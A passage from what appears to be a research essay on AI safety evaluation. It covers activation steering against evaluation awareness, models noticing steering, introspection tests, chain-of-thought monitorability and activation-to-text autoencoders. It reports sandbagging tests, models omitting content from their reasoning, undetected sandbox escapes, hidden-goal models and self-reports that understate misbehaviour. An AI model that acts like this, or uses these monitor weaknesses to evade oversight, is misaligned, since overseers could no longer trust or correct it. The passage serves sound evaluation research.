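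In other tests, rates of blackmail, research sabotage, framing people for crimes, flattery and helping to deceive users stayed near zero under every vector. The researchers also tested for sandbagging on biology questions by suppressing evaluation awareness and, separately, the model's tendency to refuse. Neither intervention significantly affected its scores.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with three new vectors, for recognising a test, knowing that someone monitors the output, and behaving differently when observed. All three made the model talk less about being tested and misbehave moderately more, but it still misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Cooperation with misuse again rose most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

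These results suggest that ordinary tests somewhat underestimate how readily the models would help with misuse. Anthropic offers another interpretation, that a model may recognise suspicious requests partly by considering whether they are tests, and might do this with real requests too. Suppressing that thought would then remove a safeguard that works in ordinary use, making the steered model more likely to help with misuse than the released one.

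The steering also did not fully remove the awareness, which makes the near-zero results less reassuring. In the blackmail test, researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and used a second model, trained to interpret activations, to look for signs that Opus 4.6 was thinking about being tested. Steering substantially reduced the share of responses with such signs, but the share remained fairly high.

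The counting rule may exaggerate that share, because a response counted if any one of the 50 tokens showed a sign of suspicion. If the tool wrongly flagged 1 percent of tokens, independently of one another, it would flag about 40 percent of responses that involved no suspicion. The decrease under steering is therefore better evidence than the rate that remained.

Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on Opus 4.8's behaviour, but considers them trends worth watching. It found that Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, again with modest effects so far. The Mythos 5 assessment includes the same kind of steering and adds steering against awareness of being graded, which changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

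### A model that notices the steering

Steering a model to reduce its evaluation awareness could give it a new reason to suspect a test. A model that notices a change to its activations has good evidence that someone is experimenting on it, and it may become more careful as a result.

Recent models know that developers use steering. In their welfare interviews, both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 said they accepted it for safety and research but had concerns about other uses. A model with that knowledge might need only a vague sense that something was unusual to guess that it was being steered.

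Write $\Delta$ for the change in misbehaviour under an awareness vector. It combines the effect of reduced suspicion $A$, the effect of noticing the steering $N$, and the effect of general disruption $D$. Under a control vector, reduced suspicion should play no part:

$$\Delta_{\text{awareness}} = A + N + D, \qquad \Delta_{\text{control}} = N' + D'$$

Subtracting the change under the control vector from the change under the awareness vector isolates $A$ only if the model notices both vectors equally and both disrupt it equally. In an invented example, misbehaviour rises by 4 percentage points under the awareness vector and 1 point under the control, so an evaluator attributes 3 points to reduced suspicion. If the model noticed only the awareness vector and became more cautious as a result, lowering misbehaviour by 5 points, the real effect of reduced suspicion would be 8 points. A model that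 notices a vector could also behave worse, for example because it concludes that nothing in the experiment has real consequences. The evaluator would then overestimate the effect.

Models may well notice one kind of vector more easily than the other, as happened with random directions and concept vectors in Lindsey's experiments. Anthropic's controls are probably better than random directions because they come from meaningful sentences, but the accounts of the steering experiments give no detection rates for either kind. Subtracting a vector instead of adding it does not guarantee that the model will miss it, since Lindsey's model noticed reversed concept vectors about as often as the originals.

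The problem may be limited, since Opus 4.1 failed to report most injections, and the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering were no better at resisting it. None of this shows that the results for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview are wrong, but a model's silence during a safety test is weak evidence that the steering had no such side effect.

### How closely effect and detection go together

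Measurements on Gemma3-27B suggest that whether a model can notice steering strong enough to change its behaviour depends on the concept. If it always could, evaluators would have no way around this problem. The measurements cover many combinations of layer and strength for three concepts, "garlic", "silk" and "wrists". To score effectiveness, a judge model rated how strongly each concept appeared in open-ended writing, such as a short story. The detection score came from asking Gemma about an injected thought.

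With "garlic", almost every setting with an effectiveness above 30 percent had a detection score above 90 percent. With "silk", one setting at layer 29 reached 48.2 percent effectiveness with no detection, and Gemma still wrote coherently and completed its tasks. The results for "wrists" were too noisy to identify a usable setting. Steering in a safety test might therefore go undetected with a silk-like vector, but probably not with a garlic-like one.

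The detection score measures forced identification, in which the experiment supplies the "yes" and Gemma only has to name the concept. This is a serious weakness, because a vector that pushes "garlic" into a short story will also tend to push it into that answer, so some of the link between effectiveness and detection comes from the way the test works. For "silk", the score may understate detection, since Gemma might have detected a disturbance without being able to name it.

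In Qwen3-32B, the same procedure produced one correct identification in 14,040 trials, compared with an average rate of 31.6 percent for Gemma. But steering barely worked in Qwen, where effectiveness never exceeded 5.6 percent, so the result does not show that effective steering can go undetected. Results for three everyday nouns should not be expected to apply to a vector for evaluation awareness, which has to be measured separately.

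### Controls that would separate the two effects

Evaluators could first measure how often the model detects steering, using the same vectors, layers and strength as the safety test. In separate conversations, they would ask the model whether anything had changed, mixing runs with awareness vectors, control vectors and no steering. They could then choose control vectors that the model reports as often as the awareness vectors and that disrupt ordinary tasks as much. Since the model may not report everything it registers, a probe trained to recognise steering should also respond equally to both kinds of vector.

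Asking a model about steering during the safety test would undermine the test, because the model would learn from the question that it was in an experiment. Researchers could use this effect in a separate control by running the test with and without steering, and in each case comparing runs where they tell the model that they might be altering its activations with runs where they don't. If the statement alone makes an unsteered model more careful, noticing real steering could plausibly do the same. If the statement has no effect, the concern is weaker, though a model might react differently to evidence from its own activations than to a sentence in a prompt.

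Varying the steering strength would help too. If misbehaviour starts to rise at strengths where the model almost never detects the steering, detection is unlikely to be the cause. If behaviour changes only once the model begins to detect the steering, the result remains ambiguous. Suppressing the features that control whether a model reports an injection would be less useful, because this might stop the report without affecting the model's other reactions.

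The last control reduces the model's suspicion without steering, by making the test more realistic. Evaluators can, for instance, start from transcripts of real work, where Anthropic found almost no evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. If misbehaviour rose similarly in these tests, the rise couldn't be a reaction to steering. The comparison only works if the realistic cases offer the same opportunities for harm, and everyday coding sessions rarely offer some of them, such as an opportunity for blackmail.

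## How introspection tests compare with measures of explainability

Evaluators can already check an explanation of a model's behaviour by comparing it with what happens when they change the input, with what the model does next, or with the model's activations. An introspection score is worth adding only if the model's own report provides information that these measures don't.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what produced the output. When a model classifies text, an evaluator can test this by deleting words. Suppose a model reads the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb", gives "positive" a probability of 0.90, and explains that it relied on "acting is superb". ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, scores such explanations in two ways. Write $f(x)$ for the probability of the original answer given the text $x$,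 and $r$ for the words in the explanation:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

If deleting those words lowers the probability to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60, so the words mattered. If the words alone give 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, so they account for nearly all of the answer. A good explanation scores high on the first measure and low on the second. If the model had credited "plot" instead, the scores might have been 0.02 and 0.40. (All these figures are invented.)

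Deleting words can leave strange text, which alone may lower the probability. Evaluators can check for this by deleting the same number of words at random, much as Ferrara compared targeted alterations with random ones.

A good score doesn't show self-knowledge, because any reader can guess that a word like "superb" matters. Belinda Li of MIT CSAIL makes this point with the sentence "Paris is the capital of", in which "Paris" and "capital" obviously matter more than "the". An introspection test would need examples where the important words are hard to guess, and it would need to compare the model's answers with a second model's guesses.

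For longer answers, evaluators often plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue in the prompt, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint is the likely cause, and the evaluator checks whether the model's written reasoning shows that it used the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that are now well out of date. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet revealed its use of the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

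A mention rate has the same weakness as a detection rate without controls. A model that credited every hint would score 100 percent, even if it could not distinguish the hints that had changed its answer from those that had not. An introspection test would ask the model directly whether the hint influenced it, and would include hints that made no difference. It would also put the question to a second model that sees the same transcript, because any reader can see the hint but not its effect.

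### Simulatability

Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. The evaluator asks a person or another model to predict the target model's answers to new questions, with and without the explanation, and takes the difference in accuracy:

$$S = \text{accuracy}_{\text{with}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}$$

The new questions should differ from the one the model explained, or the explanation could raise the score by giving away the answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), another paper led by Yanda Chen, gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation was misleading, however reasonable it sounded. The researchers found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed this test, and that people's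 plausibility ratings did not indicate whether an explanation would pass.

A useful explanation scores well on simulatability regardless of its source. To turn simulatability into an introspection test, an evaluator could have a second model explain the same transcript. If the target's explanation raises a predictor's accuracy by 12 points and the second model's raises it by 11, the target's access to its internal states has contributed at most about one point. The choice of predictor also matters. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations, and these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

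### Monitorability of written reasoning

Most leading models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

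The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because written reasoning can leave out most of the computation behind an answer and still contain enough for a monitor to catch the model cheating.

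*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, proposes three kinds of test. In the first, evaluators change the input, for example by planting a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect the effect in the model's reasoning. In the second, they give the model problems with known solution methods and check whether its reasoning follows one of them. In the third, they have the monitor predict a property of the output, such as whether the model gamed the tests for its code. Monitors given the model's reasoning did better than those given only its actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

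The paper's metric is the product of two rates, which *Monitoring Monitorability* calls g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores zero. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.1's concept-injection result would be 0.20 × 1.00, or 0.20. Mistral-7B, which reported a change on nearly every run in one set, would score about 0.10. But a model that answered by coin flip would score 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is higher than Opus 4.1's score even though the answers would carry no information. Evaluators comparing self-reports with a monitor should therefore publish both rates as well as their product.

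Monitorability is getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked it through AISI's pre-release testing and found that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One is models' need for written reasoning on hard problems. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested managed problems of about 6 minutes at most.

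Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, and its report has no data on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. This excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version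 of the model with its safeguards off.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, which makes the loss of oversight more serious. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, investigates the causes by measuring two proxies for monitorability, which are how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes there. Models can do more without written reasoning as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

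OpenAI's findings about how well models can control their written reasoning have become less reassuring. In March 2026, it reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and quickly got worse with further post-training. By November, it had found that reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, could increase their control. The first result seems to have depended on how developers were training models at the time. Models' growing ability to work without written reasoning may be harder to avoid, because it comes from making the base model better at predicting text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this trend and wants every leading developer to publish how this ability changes as its models get better at predicting text.

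Training can distort self-reports too. If a developer penalises a model for admitting in an interview that it took shortcuts, the model may learn to stop admitting it. Developers routinely train models on how to answer users, so this could easily happen by accident.

Training can also make reasoning more monitorable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. This needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to fool one. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models where it had become harder, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor. But reasoning that predicts an output well can still leave out the motive for it, so evaluators would still need planted hints or another known cause to check for omissions.

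As models carry out more steps without writing them down, evaluators have more reason to ask about those steps. An introspection score could show whether a model can report them. However, a model that can omit something from its written reasoning on request can presumably omit it from an answer too.

### Translating activations into text

Evaluators can also translate the model's activations directly into text, without relying on the model's own account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this, built from two modified copies of the model under study.

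1. The researchers run text through the original model and record the activation vector $h$ for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives that vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short snippets describing it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the snippets and produces a vector $\hat{h}$, its best guess at the original.
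4. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ as small as possible on average. The reconstructor learns to make better guesses, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to them.

To score the result, the researchers compare the average error with the error from guessing the average vector $\bar{h}$ every time:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

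FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. For example, if the original vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.7, 0.1), the squared error is 0.03. If that error is typical, and always guessing the average vector gives a typical error of 0.10, the FVE is 1 − 0.03/0.10 = 0.7. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the paper reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer wrote nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

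Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, even before the user mentioned vodka. Following this lead, the researchers found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Questioning the model would probably not have produced this lead, because nobody yet knew what to ask about.

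In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces the internal features that contribute to an output, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive, whereas a search of the descriptions for the word "deception" would have suggested that it had.

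NLAs also pick up suspicions that a model doesn't voice. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26 percent of problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. No one can check these readings against what the model believes, but the researchers found that the readings changed as expected. They fell or stayed level when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, rose when the researchers steered the model toward evaluation awareness, and fell when they steered it away.

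However, NLAs can miss evidence that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the readings showed less awareness than the model expressed in its text. The readings covered only 50 tokens of a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion didn't mention it. If a reading shows no sign of suspicion, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

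Anthropic also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing the system that scores its answers. An AI investigator uncovered the goal in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with NLAs and in under 3 percent without them. NLAs did not significantly help the investigator find more of the odd habits that served the goal. Introspection adapters revealed some of the habits of a model with a similar goal, but never the goal itself. The two methods may therefore complement each other, though no one has compared them on the same model.

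Most of the invented details in NLA descriptions are specific. For instance, when the input text is about Korean historical records, a description may name a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several tokens. These rules come from statements about the input text, which anyone can check, and may not hold for statements about the model's reasoning. What the descriptions include also depends on the layer. An NLA at a later layer of the Haiku model described some of the model's habits but never referred to the goal behind them.

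NLAs are also slow and take a lot of compute. They generate hundreds of words to describe each activation, so an auditor can read only parts of a long transcript. Simpler tools need less compute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that uses one fixed calculation per layer to read the concepts a model represents, but it produces single words rather than sentences.

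Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. One reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is the concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Anthropic still tries to confirm what NLAs suggest with independent methods before fully trusting it.

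### Why not just ask the model?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA over the simpler method of showing a model the transcript afterwards and asking whether it suspected a test. A model that rereads the transcript may put together clues it hadn't noticed at the time, so its answer could describe a suspicion it has only just formed. The NLA's verbalizer has less opportunity to do this because it sees only a single vector. The model might also lie about its suspicion, whereas the verbalizer's training rewards it for describing the vector as fully as possible.

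Both arguments seem right, but neither makes the NLA a fully independent source of evidence about the model. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, so it may share the model's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, in a form it can't express in words, and that an NLA might miss it too. Developers could also make the NLA unreliable by training models against it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a post on a personal blog, warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions would teach them to satisfy the reader.

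### When the accounts disagree

One of the Opus 4.6 experiments compares the model's behaviour with its text and the NLA descriptions. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but its background instructions contained a line of code that gave a small reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42. Without the line it always gave an odd one, so the line changed its behaviour. Opus 4.6 never mentioned the reward in its text, but the NLA descriptions included both the reward and a suspicion that the exercise was an alignment test.

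The model's text and the outside reading therefore disagree. Suppose an evaluator then asks the model whether anything besides the request affected its choice. The model's answer is a third account, and the table shows how to interpret the possible combinations.

| Self-report | Written reasoning | Outside reading of activations | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward mattered | Mentions the reward | Shows the reward | The reward probably mattered, though all three accounts may only reflect the line in the prompt |
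| Reward mattered | Silent | Shows the reward | The model can report what its reasoning left out, or it worked out the answer by rereading the prompt |
| Reward didn't matter | Silent | Shows the reward | The model can't report the influence or is hiding it, or it represented the reward without acting on it |
| Reward didn't matter | Mentions the reward | Shows the reward | The self-report is probably wrong, perhaps because of a learned habit of denial |
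| Reward mattered | Silent | Shows nothing | The self-report is a guess from the text, or the tool read the wrong token or layer |
| Reward didn't matter | Silent | Shows nothing | Either the reward played no part or all three accounts missed it |

Agreement between the three accounts is less informative than it looks, because the line about the reward is in the prompt, so the model's self-report, its written reasoning and the NLA's output can all reflect it. In this case, the evaluator can find out whether the line caused the behaviour by removing it. In the last row, for example, the change in behaviour would show that all three accounts had left out the cause.

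The second row is the interesting one for introspection, and the researchers' next step suggests a way to test it. They edited the NLA descriptions so that even numbers carried a penalty instead of a reward. They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations at the last character of the reward line. With the prompt unchanged, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when a random vector was added instead.

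An evaluator could make the same edit and ask the model what the instructions rewarded. If the model answers from its internal state, its answer should change with the edit. If it rereads the prompt, it should still answer that even numbers earn a reward, and so should a second model that sees only the text. This test would extend concept injection from single words such as "bread" to a simple belief about the situation, which is closer to what a safety evaluator needs. A control question about an unrelated penalty would show whether the edit just makes the model talk about penalties.

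The original result is fragile, so the test would need a more reliable example. Small changes to the prompt affect whether Opus 4.6 gives even numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour in the version of the model that customers use.

### Training models to explain themselves

If outside tools are slow and current self-reports are unreliable, developers could train models to give better ones. Li makes the fullest case for this. Detailed reverse engineering of a network can be faithful, but it is too slow for the largest models. A chain of thought is easy to read but may not match the model's computation. A model trained to describe its own workings might do so both quickly and accurately, because it can use representations it already has, which an outside tool would first have to learn to interpret.

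Li gives the example of a model that diagnoses acid reflux. If a doctor asked why, a faithful explanation would mention whether the doctor's own suggested diagnosis had influenced the answer. The doctor could then tell the model to ignore such suggestions. For this to work, the model's description of itself and its behaviour must be linked in both directions. Training that makes the model less easily swayed should change its description of itself, and training it to describe itself as unswayed should change its behaviour. The second kind of training is risky as well as useful, because if the behaviour doesn't change, the developer has trained the model to give a reassuring but false description.

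Li counts a model as introspective only if it explains itself better than another model with the same resources could, and correctly concludes that introspective methods are superior by definition. The definition doesn't establish how many models qualify, and the evidence so far is divided. Training a model to explain itself may also change how it works, which would make the explanations it learned out of date. Developers would then have to keep recalculating the correct explanations as training went on.

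Kush Varshney, who leads work on trustworthy AI at IBM, doubts that "introspection" is the right word for this technology. In *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, Brodsky quotes Varshney's view that it is "really just a form of interpretability" and that terms borrowed from human cognition are fine as long as nobody takes them literally. Varshney also warns that a model might invent a reason that fits its output, and wants people to interpret whatever a model reports about itself.

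For an evaluator, whether a method needs the model's cooperation matters more than what the method is called. A probe or an NLA reads the activations whether or not the model would have disclosed what they contain. A model that has learned to explain itself can still withhold information, unless the training has also made it honest. So even a model that explains itself very well would need occasional checks with outside tools, and those checks would cover only the questions the tools can answer.

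### Official criteria

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI, which are the best-known official criteria for explanations. The principles predate chatbots like Claude and don't specifically cover introspection, but self-report tests fit under some of them.

| NIST principle | What it requires | Related self-report test |
|---|---|---|
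| Explanation | The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | None needed, since any answer would do |
| Meaningful | The intended audience can understand the explanation | Whether a reader can use the report, as in simulatability tests |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works | Planted hints, prompt edits and most tests of self-description |
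| Knowledge limits | The system operates only where it was designed to, and only when it is confident enough in its output | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy, and whether the model declines questions it can't answer |

A fluent confabulation can satisfy NIST's first two principles, so introspection tests mainly concern the third, explanation accuracy. NIST separates this from the accuracy of the decision, so a model can give the right answer and the wrong reason for it. Concept injection fits the principle less well, because a model that reports an injected thought is describing its internal process but isn't explaining an output that anyone wanted. Reports about feelings fit even less well, because there is no agreed account of the process to compare them with.

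The fourth principle supports giving credit for a refusal to guess, as when the models in Ferrara's tests declined to name a layer.

The principles set no pass mark and no method of measurement, so a developer couldn't cite them to show that a given introspection score is good enough. They also don't require the explanation to come from the model itself. Neither does the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, and it can do so without asking the model anything.

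## What a test would have to show before a release decision could rest on it

There is no official pass mark, so an evaluator has to start from the claim the developer wants to make. An introspection result could support any of four claims, and good evidence for a modest claim does little to support a more ambitious one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can sometimes detect a planted change | More reports on altered runs than on untouched ones, with controls against rival explanations | Exists for several models |
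| It detects most changes of a stated kind | A high detection rate on a random sample of that kind, and few false alarms on both ordinary and odd prompts | Exists only for models trained on the test, and only for changes like those in training |
| Its reports about natural states are accurate | Agreement with an independent record, beyond what a second model or a generic answer achieves | Positive on a few narrow tasks, mostly negative for behaviour that matters to safety |
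| Its denial is evidence that nothing is wrong | Very few misses, even when nobody planted the problem and the model has a reason to hide it | Does not exist |

### Detecting a planted change

Results from several models already support the most modest claim. Claude Opus 4.1 reported and named about ten injected concepts in 50 trials and reported none in 100 control trials. If injections made no difference, the chance of all ten reports falling on injection trials would be less than 1 in 100,000. Lindsey picked the best layer and strength from a search, but luck would be an unlikely explanation even if the search had covered several hundred settings.

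A developer should allow for the possibility that a model will notice steering during a safety test, but can't rely on the reports of a model that misses about four in five injections.

A developer who claims that a model detects most changes first has to specify the kind of change, including how the researchers built the vectors, where they added them and how strongly. The evaluator should then test a random sample of these changes. The sample can be small if the model detects them reliably. For example, if a model detects all 29 changes in a random sample, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that its true detection rate is above 90 percent, because a model with a rate of exactly 90 percent would detect all 29 only 4.7 percent of the time.

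Only specially trained models have come close to meeting the standard for a release decision, and the detector that Fonseca Rivera and Africa retested missed almost all vectors built by quite different methods. A developer could honestly claim only that such a model detects vectors built by a particular method.

### Reporting natural states

A release decision would more often depend on a model's reports about states and tendencies that arose naturally than on reports about injected ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cautions that concept injection is a highly artificial setting, and that the mechanisms behind it may not extend to other kinds of introspection. A good injection score therefore can't replace a test of natural self-reports.

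Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran such a test on nine behavioural evaluations, with models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured how often each model showed a given behaviour in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. In the sycophancy evaluation, each situation was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model dropped a correct answer when a user pushed back.

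They compared the model's predictions with several others that did not depend on self-knowledge:

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
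| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

An evaluator who never consulted the model would have predicted its behaviour better than the model did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, but little knowledge of how their own behaviour differs. Frontier models were better than other models at predicting AI assistants in general, but no better at identifying their own tendencies.

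A null result means little when all models behave alike, because there is almost no model-specific behaviour to know about. But models differed widely on two evaluations of how AI agents follow policy, and on both, the correlation between their self-reports from a description and their behaviour was under 0.1.

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that, on behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. On sycophancy and on a test of misuse under pressure, they denied the behaviour almost every time. Self-reports therefore tend to err towards making a release look safer.

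A developer that cites a self-report could easily include the comparison with "AI agents in general", since it needs few resources and no special access. The same comparison is much harder for internal states, such as an unspoken suspicion of being in a test, because the available records, such as translations of activations into text, are uncertain.

### How many alarms would be real

Even if a model's reports do carry information, their value depends on how often the model raises false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false positives in $n$ control trials is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible, at one-sided 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

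$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Lindsey's 100 clean controls allow a true false-positive rate as high as about 3 percent. The two models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* had only 30 and 50 controls, which allow rates of up to 9.5 and 5.8 percent. The true rates may be far lower, but an evaluator can't assume they are.

Suppose an overseer runs 1,000 checks, of which 10 involve tampering. A model with a 20 percent detection rate catches 2 and misses 8. At a false-positive rate of 3 percent, it also raises about 30 false alarms on the other 990 checks, so only about 6 percent of its alarms are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of checks involve tampering and the model detects a share $d$ of those, then

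$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table repeats the calculation with measured rates from two other experiments and with two sets of invented figures. The last column gives the chance that tampering occurred, given that the model reported nothing. Before anyone asked the model, that chance was 1 percent.

| Case | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Chance of tampering after a "no" |
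|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, with the highest plausible false-positive rate | 20% | 3% | 2 | 8 | 30 | 6% | 0.83% |
| Qwen-32B, with the document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 4 | 6 | 8 | 34% | 0.61% |
| Gemma3-12B, choosing among ten positions or "none" | 66% | 12.2% | 7 | 3 | 121 | 5% | 0.39% |
| Invented | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1 | 10 | 48% | 0.10% |
| Invented | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.10% |

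The Qwen figures, from *Latent Introspection*, are for concepts that the model detected well. The Gemma row uses rates from *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* and counts only injections that the model located correctly. Gemma detects over three times as many changes as Opus 4.1, but when it reports a change, the report is slightly less likely to be correct.

How many false alarms a useful test can raise depends on how much work it takes to follow up each alarm. If an overseer can accept one false alarm for every real one, a model with a 20 percent detection rate needs a false-positive rate no higher than about 0.2 percent, and demonstrating that would take roughly 1,500 clean controls. With a 90 percent detection rate, the limit rises to 0.9 percent, and about 330 clean controls would be enough.

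Tampering in 1 percent of checks is also a high rate. If it occurred in one check in 10,000, only about 8 percent of alarms would be real, even in the best row of the table.

Asking the same question ten times wouldn't solve the problem. If the answers were independent, Opus 4.1 would catch 89 percent of changes at least once, but at a 3 percent false-positive rate it would also raise at least one false alarm in 26 percent of checks where nothing had been changed. The answers aren't independent, because models detect some concepts readily and others almost never. Repeating the question would do little to help a model detect a concept it consistently misses.

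### Why an admission counts for more than a denial

The same arithmetic applies to testing whether a model has a hidden goal. It is also relevant to the tempting rule that evaluators can open an investigation because a model reports a problem, but can't close one just because the model denies having any.

There is an obvious objection to this rule. If an admission raises the probability of a problem, a denial must lower it, because the probability before asking is the average of the two possible results, weighted by how often each occurs. That is correct, but the two changes can differ greatly in size. An answer multiplies the odds of a problem by one of these ratios:

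$$\text{admission: } \frac{d}{f} \qquad\qquad \text{denial: } \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

With a 20 percent detection rate and a 3 percent false positive rate, an admission multiplies the odds by 6.7 and a denial multiplies them by 0.82. An admission therefore raises a 1 percent risk to about 6 percent, which may well justify a closer look, while a denial lowers it only to 0.83 percent.

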